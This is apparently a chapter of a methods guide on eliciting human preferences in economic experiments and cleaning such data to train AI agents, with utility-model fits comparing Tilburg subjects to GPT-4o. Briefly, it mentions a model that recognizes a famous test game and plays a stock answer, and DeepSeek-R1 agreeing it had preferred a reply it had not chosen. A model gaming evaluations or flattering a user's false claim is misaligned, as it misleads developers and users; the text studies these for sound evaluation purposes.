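She prefers the gamble to $3.00 and prefers $3.50 to the gamble, so her certainty equivalent lies between those amounts. Researchers usually take the midpoint, $3.25, which can be wrong by up to 25 cents. The gamble pays $2.50 on average, so by that estimate she values it at 30% more than its average payoff. A computer then draws one row and pays her according to her choice in it. She can't gain by misreporting her preferences, because her choice in a row matters only if the computer draws that row.

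An eight-row choice list yields eight preference pairs for training, but together they amount to little more than one fact about the participant. A developer who counts them as eight independent choices will overstate the evidence. A participant who switches back and forth between the columns has no single certainty equivalent. Some researchers therefore allow only one switch, which tidies the data but can hide a participant's confusion.

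Some lists of this kind don't give a certainty equivalent. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses nine lottery choices from each of 64 people in Sydney and 997 in Hong Kong, and ten from each of 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. In the Dhaka and Nanjing lists, both options were risky. One Dhaka lottery, for instance, paid either 6 or 8, with probabilities that changed from row to row. The switching point therefore indicates how averse to risk someone is, but not what sure sum they would value the same as a given lottery.

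Another option is to ask the questions in random order instead of showing them in a list. For the data in *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016), each of 27 people made 200 choices between a sure sum of up to 49 Swiss francs and some chance of winning 50. A computer picked the sum and the chance at random each time. Participants who don't see a list can't simply pick a row to switch at, but the researcher has to estimate the certainty equivalent from many choices.

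### Naming a price truthfully

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, proposed in 1964, has the participant state the value of a gamble directly and removes her reason to exaggerate it. She owns the gamble and names the lowest price at which she would sell it. A computer then draws a price at random, say between $0 and $25. If the draw is at least as high as her price, she sells the gamble for the amount drawn. Otherwise she keeps it.

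Her stated price determines only whether she sells, and the computer's draw determines what she is paid. Suppose the gamble is worth $3.25 to her and she asks for $5. If the computer draws $4, she keeps the gamble when she could have sold it for $4. If she asks for $2 and the computer draws $2.50, she sells the gamble for less than it is worth to her. Misstating her value makes no difference when the draw falls outside the gap between her true value and her stated price. Stating her true value is therefore never worse for her than any other answer, and is sometimes better.

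The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. If every price from $0 to $25 is equally likely, asking for $5 costs her

(5 − 3.25)² / (2 × 25) ≈ $0.06

on average. A participant who misunderstands the rules and haggles as if at a market will hardly notice the loss. The argument also assumes that she values the gamble the same way inside this procedure as outside it, and people who violate expected utility theory need not do so. The price list shares this second problem, since it is essentially the same procedure with the possible prices written out in rows. Its advantage is that people find a row easier to understand.

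### Options with several features

Many of an agent's decisions involve more than money and risk. In a discrete-choice experiment, the researcher describes each option by a few attributes, varies their levels, and asks people to choose between options. For an agent that books travel, the attributes could be price ($200, $250, $300 or $350), travel time (4, 6 or 8 hours) and whether the ticket is refundable. That makes 24 possible tickets and 276 possible pairs, so each participant sees only some of the pairs.

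Choosing the pairs takes most of the effort. Price and travel time have to vary separately, because if the cheap tickets were always the slow ones, the researcher could not tell whether people who chose the fast tickets disliked long journeys or liked expensive tickets. Pairs in which one ticket is better in every respect reveal no trade-off, but including one or two helps catch people who aren't reading.

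Suppose a traveller picks an 8-hour ticket at $200 over a 4-hour one at $300, but takes the 4-hour ticket once it costs $250. If the tickets are otherwise alike, saving four hours is worth between $50 and $100 to her, or $12.50 to $25 an hour. An agent can use this estimate to choose between tickets she has never seen. The same design works where no market exists. In the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas about self-driving cars are part of Psych-201, people choose which of two groups a car should spare.

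### Asking what people expect

Players' moves in a game depend on what they expect others to do as well as on their preferences. In the trust game with payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 20, a selfish first mover gets 30 points if she doesn't invest. If she invests, she gets 50 if her partner gives back and 20 if he keeps. She therefore expects to gain from investing only if she thinks the chance that he will give back is above one-third. A refusal to invest may reflect distrust, and asking her to estimate that chance helps show whether it does.

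A common way to reward honest estimates is a quadratic scoring rule. The participant states a probability *q* that her partner gives back. She receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² euros if he does and 1 − *q*² if he doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *p*, she can expect

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. If she believes the chance is 70%, she expects to earn 79 cents by saying 70%, 75 cents by saying 50%, and 70 cents by saying 100%. People who dislike risk may still move their answers towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever the partner does.

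Paying participants for both their moves and their estimates in the same game creates another problem. An investor could predict that her partner will keep the money so that the payment for a correct estimate would offset her loss if that happens. Van Leeuwen and Alger avoided this by paying for moves in one game and for estimates in another.

### Stakes, participants and software

Real stakes discourage people from giving answers just to look good, such as being generous with imaginary money. Paying for only one randomly drawn task, as at Tilburg, weakens those stakes. In the choices13k example, machine A pays $3.55 more than machine B on average. A worker would receive a tenth of the difference, and only if the computer drew that problem from the 17 or so she answered, so choosing the worse machine cost her about two cents on average. Fewer questions with larger payments would give her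 more reason to think. Researchers have to use hypothetical stakes for fatal accidents and for sums too large to pay out. For smaller losses, they can give people money first and let them lose some of it, although people may treat it as the researcher's money and gamble more freely.

The next decision is whether to question many people briefly or a few at length. Existing datasets differ enormously in this respect:

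| Data | People | Answers per person, on average |
|---|---|---|
| MobLab games, as counted by Kolluri and colleagues | 68,790 | 1.2 |
| SocSci210 | 400,491 | 7 |
| choices13k, as counted in *SimBench* | 14,711 | 17 |
| Psych-201 | 208,021 | 125 |
| Sure sum or a chance of 50 francs | 27 | 200 |

One answer from each of many people gives a good estimate of what a population does, but not of how consistent each person is. An agent for a single user needs many answers from that user, or at least from people who each answered enough questions to show how individuals differ.

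When people get feedback between repetitions of a question, a changed answer may reflect learning rather than carelessness. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) analyses CPC18, a public dataset of choices between gambles in which participants in Israel made an average of 517 usable decisions each. They faced each problem 25 times, but as Bourgin and colleagues explain, after the first five rounds they could see what both gambles had paid. A researcher who wants to measure carelessness should repeat questions without feedback, and space them out so that people don't just repeat the answer they remember.

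Adding more participants of the same kind eventually improves a model very little. When Oh and Gobet trained models on growing portions of Psych-101, each doubling of the data improved predictions less than the one before. Kolluri and colleagues saw their results level off at about 10% of participants. Both groups used fairly small models, so larger ones might benefit from more data. Still, a developer with money left after a decent pilot should probably spend it on new situations before more participants.

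Response times are worth keeping because they are easy to record and cannot be recovered later. A slow answer often means that the options were close, and some of the training methods described later use this information. Binz and colleagues extracted nearly four million response times from a subset of Psych-101. Times from online workers need more caution than laboratory times, since a pause may only mean that the worker was interrupted.

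Two free programs, z-Tree and oTree, can handle most of the practical work of running an experiment. z-Tree runs on networked computers in a laboratory, while oTree runs in a web browser, so it also suits online and field studies. Chen and colleagues point to the archive of peer-reviewed games that researchers have built on such platforms, including games about auctions, bargaining, reciprocity and risk. Researchers who start from one of these games have less to program and can compare their results with earlier ones.

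### Turning a trial into text

A language model needs the trial as text. A trustee's decision at Tilburg could become:

> You are the second player. The first player has invested. If you press R, you both get 50 points. If you press K, you get 80 points and the first player gets 20. Each point is worth 17 eurocents. You press K.

In Psych-101 and Psych-201, double angle brackets mark the human's response for the training program. Each transcript covers a whole session, because earlier trials can affect later ones. Oh and Gobet divide it into the instructions, the stimuli (here the payoffs), the feedback after each choice, and the person's previous choices. In their tests on models trained this way, replacing the details of stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders removed 75.7% of what the models had learned. A transcript that leaves out the payoffs to save space is therefore probably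 a poor record of the decision.

Sessions can also be too long for a model to process. The median Psych-101 session has 4,183 tokens (word fragments), but the longest has 44,599. Oh and Gobet trained models with different token limits. Those limited to 32,768 tokens lost 2.5% of trials, those limited to 8,192 lost a quarter, and one limited to 4,096 lost 39.6%. A developer with a small model may do better using experiments with short sessions.

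Information is also lost when an experiment is put into text, before any tokens are counted. The text of the trust game leaves out the laboratory, the other people in it and the time the trustee took to decide. Pictures are replaced by descriptions such as "a small white triangle", which state the size, colour and shape that participants had to identify for themselves. Binz and colleagues also simplified some instructions, and they acknowledge that using text introduces a bias against experiments that words can't express.

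The transcriber may also make mistakes. The team behind Psych-101 wrote its transcripts by hand, while contributors submitted those in Psych-201. For SocSci210, Kolluri and colleagues had an AI agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini convert each study's files into a description of the person, the question and the answer. This makes it practical to convert hundreds of studies, but if the agent misreads one column of a file, it records the wrong answer for thousands of people. Comparing a sample of transcripts with the original materials takes little effort and can catch such errors.

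### Experiments the model may already know

A language model's pretraining text, much of it from the web, probably includes published experiments. It may contain papers and textbooks that describe the ultimatum game, and even raw data such as the choices13k files, which anyone can download from GitHub. A model that behaves like the original participants may therefore be repeating a known result. This also makes a published experiment a doubtful test of whether fine-tuning carries over to new situations, even if the developer left that experiment out of the fine-tuning data.

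Binz and colleagues checked Psych-101 for this with a method called LogProber. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to successive tokens, and fits a curve to the running total:

f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here *x* is the position in the text. In a text the model has memorized, the first few words make the rest easy to predict, so the total soon stops falling and *B* is large. Binz and colleagues treated log *B* ≥ 1 as suspicious, tested each experiment's transcript up to the first human choice, and found no evidence of contamination.

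This is reassuring about the transcripts, but the team wrote their wording, so there was little reason to expect a model to have memorized it. A model could still have learned from a paper that people reject low offers, and the check would not detect that. The problem also grows over time, because later models can learn from the published transcripts. Psych-201's test data are in a restricted repository, which should prevent most automated collection but can't stop people from sharing the files.

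Changing the payoffs gives better protection. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing test games from the very large number of possible payoffs, descriptions and institutional settings, so that a developer cannot prepare a model for each one. They add that if a model recognizes a famous game and just plays fair, this will be detectable because its choices will not respond to the payoffs. But new payoffs require new human answers for comparison, or a formula that predicts what people would choose. A developer who runs her own experiment can collect those answers after the model's pretraining has ended and keep them offline until she has finished testing.

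## Checking that recorded answers express preferences

A trustee who presses "give back" appears to prefer 50 points each to 80 for himself. But he might have misread the payoffs, or he might have kept the 80 points if the question had been worded differently, and the record would look the same. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference can be sincere, but an agent trained on it learns the effects of how the question was asked as well as what the person values.

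### Answers that depend on the question

If people have settled preferences, they should rank two gambles the same way whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people often rank them differently. In one pair, the first gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The 173 subjects first chose within six such pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Every time 127 of the subjects (73%) had chosen the gamble with the better chance of winning, they asked a higher price for the other one. A common explanation is that people who name a price start from the biggest prize and adjust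 too little for the chance of missing it.

If a developer turned these answers into preference pairs for DPO, the likely win would be the preferred option in pairs built from choices and the rejected option in pairs built from prices. An agent trained on the prices would take gambles that the same people turn down, and one trained on a mixture would get contradictory labels for the same pair. Certainty equivalents from a price list are also prices, so they are safer as training data for an agent that buys and sells than for one that chooses between options.

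Wording can also reverse a choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% took the certain option. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are the same, but only 22% of 155 respondents took the certain option.

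A dataset that contained only one of these versions would show a clear majority for one option, but the researcher's wording would have determined which one. If a developer pooled both versions and left the wording out of the prompt, 47% of the labels would favour the certain option. The public would appear nearly evenly split, although each version produced a large majority.

A decoy is an option that few people choose but that makes a similar, better option more attractive. In one experiment in *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group was also offered a less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%, and 52% took the cash. If a developer splits these three-way choices into pairs, the elegant pen wins 47% of its comparisons with the cash instead of 36%. The same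 could happen when annotators rank several chatbot replies together and one reply is a poor version of another. A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot represent this effect.

Collecting more answers does not remove any of these effects, because they shift most affected people's answers in the same direction. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted answer.

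### Inconsistent ratings in alignment data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such problems in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view but respond because someone asked. The concept comes from Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one of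 these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive.

The classification depends on the researchers' own view of what people can plausibly have preferences about, so unsurprisingly they classified every case involving a greeting as a non-attitude. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items had gaps of 15 points or more, but in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs did.

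Averaging the PluriHarms ratings across annotators removes some inconsistencies but not others. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. In another, both ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. In each of these two pairs, more than a fifth of annotators rated the two versions over 30 points apart. For the app, the individual differences cancelled out, and the two averages differed by about one point. For the reactor, one version averaged 80 and the other 65. This 15-point gap is an effect of wording only if the reactor prompts are equivalent, which one researcher decided. The higher-rated version mentions "ignoring alarms", and some annotators may reasonably have considered it worse.

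According to the paper's abstract, dropping inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. The 13 points, however, are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix, verdicts are majority votes among five annotators. Compared with drawing the five from everyone, drawing them only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix does not show how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

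This analysis also uses "inconsistent" in an unusual sense, to describe people whose ratings vary a lot among prompts on the same theme compared with how much their ratings vary overall. Someone who rates mild and severe self-harm prompts very differently could count as inconsistent without ever changing her mind. Since the inconsistent annotators were also more permissive, a developer who dropped them might remove a point of view along with the noise.

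Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, with 15 participants and two pairs of prompts. Two participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to prompts with the same meaning. The survey was too small to establish how common the effect is.

### Annotators who did not notice a swap

Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, as Wang and colleagues did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether an explanation shows that the annotator had a reason for the choice. Wu used choice blindness, a method in which a researcher secretly replaces what someone has chosen and then asks for their reasons. In the original choice-blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, subjects noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

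Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and then explained some of the choices on a separate page, which showed one reply labelled as the participant's choice. On four of the 20 trials, it was actually the reply they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which contained the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

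The swaps fooled some participants more than others. In 21% of swapped trials, the participant's explanation drew on the reply that Wu had substituted. In another 34.5%, it matched the reply the participant had actually chosen, so the participant still remembered something about the choice. Most of the other explanations were too vague to assign to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models first sorted the explanations, and Wu reports manual checks of the results.

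The experiment undermines the use of written reasons as proof of a preference, because people can write equally fluent reasons for the option they rejected. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants chose before the swap, so the recorded choices were their own. They also saw only one reply on the second page, while many annotation platforms keep both on the screen. Language models are not a dependable substitute for people. When Wu told DeepSeek-R1 that it had preferred the other reply, it agreed in 1.5% of cases if its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and in 51.7% if only its choice was.

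### Strain on the people who answer

The same person may also judge differently after hours of upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this. They focus mainly on sustained distress, which they suspect leads raters to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A developer could check for fatigue in much the same way.

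Their argument for why scale doesn't solve the problem is simple. If raters give a share *f* of all answers under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by δ, the overall preference for that kind of reply rises by *f* × δ. With 20% of answers affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the total moves by 3 points, however many raters there are. Shared working conditions also make large samples less informative than they look. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 within groups reduces the sample to the equivalent of

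1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent raters. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements.

The audit would look for preferences that drift during a session or as the share of distressing prompts rises. The idea loses support if the drift disappears after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the models being compared. Nobody has yet run this test on raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no results, and they plan a pilot on the outputs of three versions of a language model, which can test the measuring instrument but not the effect of strain on people. Companies hold most of the data that a full test would need.

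A developer who runs her own choice experiment can check her data more easily, because she knows who answered what and when. If she gives each participant the games in a random order, early and late games will be equally difficult on average, so a difference between early and late choices suggests fatigue, boredom or learning. The difference alone won't show which one is responsible, but giving half the participants a long break halfway through would help separate fatigue from learning.

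### Telling participants that they are training an AI

People may also answer differently because they know what the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. Participants responded to 24 offers to split $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another person. Each offer gave the participant between $1 and $6, and refusing it left both sides with nothing. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

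The group that believed it was training an AI refused more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. Participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves in the later session, so a second experiment included people whose AI would face only other participants. These people also refused more of the unfair offers.

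Participants sacrificed little by refusing an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if the computer drew that round, and less than a cent on average. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" also reminded them of the training throughout, so a single line in a consent form might have less effect.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same team, reports five experiments with this game. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each had roughly 200–300 participants, and people kept playing differently after learning that their choices no longer trained an AI. A developer who wants to know how people normally play should therefore not recruit them from an AI-training study.

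The right instructions for participants depend on what the agent is supposed to learn. Choices made without any mention of AI better reflect how people behave, so they suit an agent that simulates people. When participants choose in order to teach an AI, their choices may be closer to how they want an agent to treat others. Those choices could be more useful for an agent that bargains in public, although they may also reflect a wish to look principled.

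Participants are entitled to know how researchers will use their answers, so secrecy is a poor solution. If the ethics board agrees, a developer can tell half the participants before they choose and the other half afterwards, and offer to delete the second group's answers. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the effect of knowing beforehand. At a minimum, everyone should read the same statement, and the published dataset should include it.

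### Four checks

Repeating some questions is the cheapest check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15–20 repeats from each person. On a job of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250. Choice experiments are usually too short to provide that many repeats, since 5% of the 18 Tilburg games is about one game. One repeat per person would measure the group's consistency, but not any individual's. Even with 16 repeats, a person who matches her earlier choices 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100%.

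Rewording a question shows whether people respond to the payoffs or to their description. In the trust game, half the participants could read that giving back leaves both players with 50 points, while the other half read that it means giving up 30 of their 80 points so that both have 50. Comparing the halves requires no extra answers. If some people answer both versions on different days, the researcher can also see who changes their choice. The versions have to mean the same thing, and it is easy to change the meaning by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one version asking whether a reply is accurate and the other asking whether it is accurate and complete.

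The order of the answers should be randomised because people favour certain positions without knowing it. Wu recounts an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If "give back" appears on the left for half the participants and on the right for the others, a liking for one side adds noise but doesn't favour either answer. Recording the order lets the researcher estimate how strong that liking is.

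Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A traveller might choose a $200 ticket for an 8-hour journey over a $250 ticket for 6 hours, and the $250 ticket over a $300 ticket for 4 hours. If she then picks the $300 ticket over the $200 one, her choices form a cycle, and no fixed scores for the three tickets can explain them unless she made a mistake. The three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a person who answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. A few cycles don't show that a person lacks preferences, because someone with a real ranking who picks the option she ranks higher in each pair 80% of the time still produces a cycle 16% of the time.

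An answer can pass all four checks and still rest on a misunderstanding. A trustee who thinks that the first player gets the 80 points will misread the game in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about annotators who consistently take "helpful" to mean informative when the researcher meant something else. Asking participants to work out a few payoffs before the experiment catches misunderstandings of the game, and interviewing some of them about how they understood the question helps with misunderstandings of its wording.

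### Keeping, down-weighting or discarding answers

A changed answer is not necessarily worthless. Suppose someone prefers A to B only slightly and picks A 75% of the time. Her answers to two showings of the same question will match in only

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of cases, although her choices as a whole reveal a preference. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who judged the same pairs twice agreed with themselves 68% of the time. That is the rate we would expect if they picked the answer they preferred 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently from one moment to the next. They object to applying it where there is no preference at all, or where the variation follows the wording or the order.

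Researchers can hardly distinguish these cases using repeats alone, because a 68% match would also result if people had firm views on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. Choice experiments offer a better test because researchers can change the payoffs. Raising the payoff for an option should strengthen a weak preference for it but have no effect on a coin toss. In the Tilburg trust game, the share of subjects who gave back nearly doubled as the payoff from doing so rose. The subjects as a group were therefore responding to the game, however noisy their answers were.

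The checks then suggest different treatments:

| Finding | Likely explanation | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats match on clear choices but not on close ones | Weak preference | Keep both answers, including the one that changed |
| Repeats match no better than chance, even on clear choices | No attention or no view | Discard the person's answers |
| The answer changes with the wording | Constructed preference | Rewrite the question, or keep a balance of wordings and give the records less weight |
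| Most people are inconsistent on one question | Faulty question | Drop or rewrite the question and keep the people |
| Consistent answers, but wrong payoffs in the comprehension test | Misunderstanding | Explain again and repeat, or discard |

The developer can down-weight a record by multiplying its contribution to the training objective by a number between 0 and 1. She can also change the reward model to allow for biased raters, a method covered later with other training objectives. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by their measures produces better reward models.

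The usual accuracy score may not show whether the cleaning worked. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that a reward model found closest nearly destroyed what it learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30% did much less damage. People are also most likely to change their answers on close pairs, so it makes sense to repeat mostly those, along with a few clear pairs to identify people who aren't paying attention.

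The developer should set the rules for discarding answers before she sees the results, since otherwise she can remove people until the data support the agent she wanted. She should also compare the choices of the participants she dropped with those she kept. If the dropped participants were markedly more generous or more permissive, the cleaning has changed whose preferences the agent will learn, and she should train and report a version with everyone included.

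## Estimating preferences from choices, in people and in models

Clean records show what people chose at the payoffs they were offered. To predict their choices at other payoffs, or compare them with a language model, a developer needs a utility function that fits the records. Van Leeuwen and Alger's model is a good worked example because researchers have fitted it both to the Tilburg subjects and to GPT-4o playing the same 18 games.

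### Envy, guilt and "what if everyone did this"

Because each Tilburg subject had an equal chance of moving first or second, the model scores whole plans, such as "invest if I move first, keep if I move second". As van Leeuwen and Alger define it, the score of a plan is

(1 − κ) × own points − α × points behind − β × points ahead + κ × own points if the other player followed the same plan

The first three quantities are averages that depend on the plan and on what the player believes the other person will do. Alpha (α) measures envy, or how much the player dislikes each point by which she ends up behind. Beta (β) measures guilt, or how much she dislikes each point by which she ends up ahead. Kappa (κ) is the weight on the *homo moralis* question of what would happen if everyone acted as she does. If α, β and κ are all zero, the player is *homo economicus*. They can also be negative, and a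 player with a negative β enjoys being ahead.

The κ term does not depend on the player's beliefs, so the payoff for giving back can matter even to an investor who expects her partner to keep the money. For example, suppose a player with κ = 0.15, β = 0.1 and no envy is sure that her partner will invest when he moves first and keep the money when he moves second. At payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 20, her best plan is not to invest when she moves first and to keep the money when she moves second. If the payoff for giving back rises from 50 to 70, her best plan is to invest and give back.

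### From scores to probabilities

To allow for departures from the best plan, the logit choice rule gives each plan the probability

exp(score / λ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / λ) over all available plans

The trust game has four plans and the sequential prisoner's dilemma has eight. When the noise parameter, lambda (λ), is small compared with the differences between scores, the player nearly always picks the best plan. When it is very large, she picks almost at random.

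The trustee's choice shows how this works. With κ at zero, his decision no longer depends on what he would do as first mover, and the scores are the same as in the earlier example, 50 for giving back and 80 − 60β for keeping. The difference matters only if his partner invests. If *q* is his estimate of that chance, the rule becomes

probability of giving back = 1 / (1 + exp(*q* × (30 − 60β) / λ))

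For the Tilburg subjects, Lu and colleagues quote a β of 0.24 and a λ of 7.19, and the subjects' average estimate of *q* was 0.41. With these values, keeping scores 15.6 points more than giving back. Multiplying that difference by 0.41 and dividing by 7.19 gives 0.89, so the rule predicts that 29% of people give back. In the experiment, 27% did. GPT-4o's figures are 0.61 for β, 1.77 for λ and 0.59 for *q*. With that much guilt, giving back scores 6.6 points more than keeping, and the predicted rate of giving back is 90%, compared with 86% in the runs.

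These calculations follow Lu and colleagues in leaving out the one-half chance of being the second mover. Including it would halve every score and, with λ unchanged, change the predictions to 39% and 75%. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores it was fitted to.

The same calculation for all six trust games shows how well the formula follows the payoffs:

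| T, R, P, S | People: predicted | People: observed | GPT-4o: predicted | GPT-4o: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50, 30, 20 | 29% | 27% | 90% | 86% |
| 80, 60, 30, 20 | 41% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 80, 70, 30, 20 | 58% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 90, 50, 30, 10 | 28% | 18% | 95% | 88% |
| 90, 60, 30, 10 | 36% | 25% | 100% | 98% |
| 90, 70, 30, 10 | 49% | 40% | 100% | 98% |

The formula correctly predicts that people give back more as the payoff for doing so rises, but it overestimates their generosity in each of these games, by up to 11 percentage points. Setting κ to its fitted value of 0.10 makes the first prediction worse, raising it from 29% to 33%. The fit is worse in some other games. When a proposer offers 20 points and keeps 80, the full formula with people's average beliefs predicts that about 61% will accept, but 88% did. Some errors are inevitable because the same four numbers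 have to cover three kinds of game and more than a hundred people.

### Fitting the numbers

A researcher has to infer the parameters from the choices, and choices in one game are not enough to do this. A 27% rate of giving back at the first payoffs fits a trustee with no guilt and a λ of 12.4, who would usually keep but makes many mistakes. An equally good fit is a trustee with a β of 0.4 and a λ of 2.5, who finds the decision close and rarely errs.

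A second game separates the possible values of β and λ. When giving back yields 70 points, 51% of subjects do so, so the two moves must have almost the same score. With an average *q* of 0.54 in that game, only a β of about 0.18 and a λ of about 8 fit both rates. In the intermediate game, where giving back yields 60 points, these values predict a rate of 37%, and the observed rate was 35%.

With 18 games and four unknowns, no set of values fits everything exactly, so maximum likelihood finds the set that fits best. For each candidate set, a computer calculates the probability that the logit rule gives to every plan the subject chose, then multiplies these probabilities. The estimate is the set with the highest product. Because the search can get stuck on a set that is only better than similar sets, van Leeuwen and Alger ran it from 1,296 starting points for each person, using every combination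 of six values for each parameter.

The figures above come from pooling everyone's decisions as if one person had made them. Fitting each person separately gives very different results. The estimates of β had a median of 0.18 but ranged from −1.55 to 1.08, and van Leeuwen and Alger left 24 of the 136 subjects out of their main analysis because at least one estimate for each was above 2 or below −2. Those people may have followed a rule the formula can't express, or their choices may have been too erratic for any formula to fit.

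A finite mixture model falls between fitting one set of parameters to everyone and fitting a separate set to each person. It assumes a few types of people and estimates each type's parameters and share of the population. In a 2021 draft of the study, van Leeuwen and Alger fitted two types to 109 subjects. About 64% belonged to a type with a β of 0.36, and the rest to a type with a β of zero. The pooled estimate in the same analysis was 0.25, which describes neither type. A developer who trains an agent to have the average level of guilt may therefore give it a preference that few of the subjects had.

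Extra parameters always improve the fit, so researchers penalize them. The draft fits models to each subject's choices and selects among them with the Bayesian information criterion, which applies such a penalty. The selected model was pure self-interest for 37 of the 109 subjects. It included κ for 34 subjects, β for 35 and α for 23. Eighteen games per person are evidently too few to detect three motives in everyone.

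### How assumptions change the human benchmark

The estimates also depend on assumptions about risk. The calculations so far treat people as risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff, but 83% of the Tilburg subjects were risk-averse in a separate lottery task. The 2021 draft reports estimates that use the logarithm of the payoff, so that each extra point matters less to people the more they already have. It also reports estimates that replace subjects' stated beliefs with what other players actually did.

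| Assumptions | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, stated beliefs | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic, stated beliefs | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic, accurate beliefs | 0.30 | −0.28 | 0.36 |

The same choices thus yield estimates in which the average subject dislikes being ahead, doesn't care, or enjoys it. One reason is that risk aversion and guilt can lead to the same move. A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer an equal split because she would feel guilty about getting more, or because she fears the other player will reject an unequal one.

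The second row fits the pooled data better than the first or the third. It also uses different units, because guilt applies to the difference between the logarithms of the payoffs. In the trust game with payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 20, a trustee with logarithmic utility gives back if his β is above 0.34, rather than 0.5. Estimates from different specifications therefore can't be compared directly, and training an agent to have "human-level guilt" requires the whole specification.

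Reciprocity raises a similar problem, because a trustee who returns money may be rewarding the investor for her trust. When van Leeuwen and Alger added terms for rewarding nice moves and punishing nasty ones, the estimates of envy and guilt changed, but κ stayed almost the same.

### GPT-4o and two small reasoning models

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each game in a separate conversation, so that it had no record of earlier games. They then fitted the Tilburg formula by the same method.

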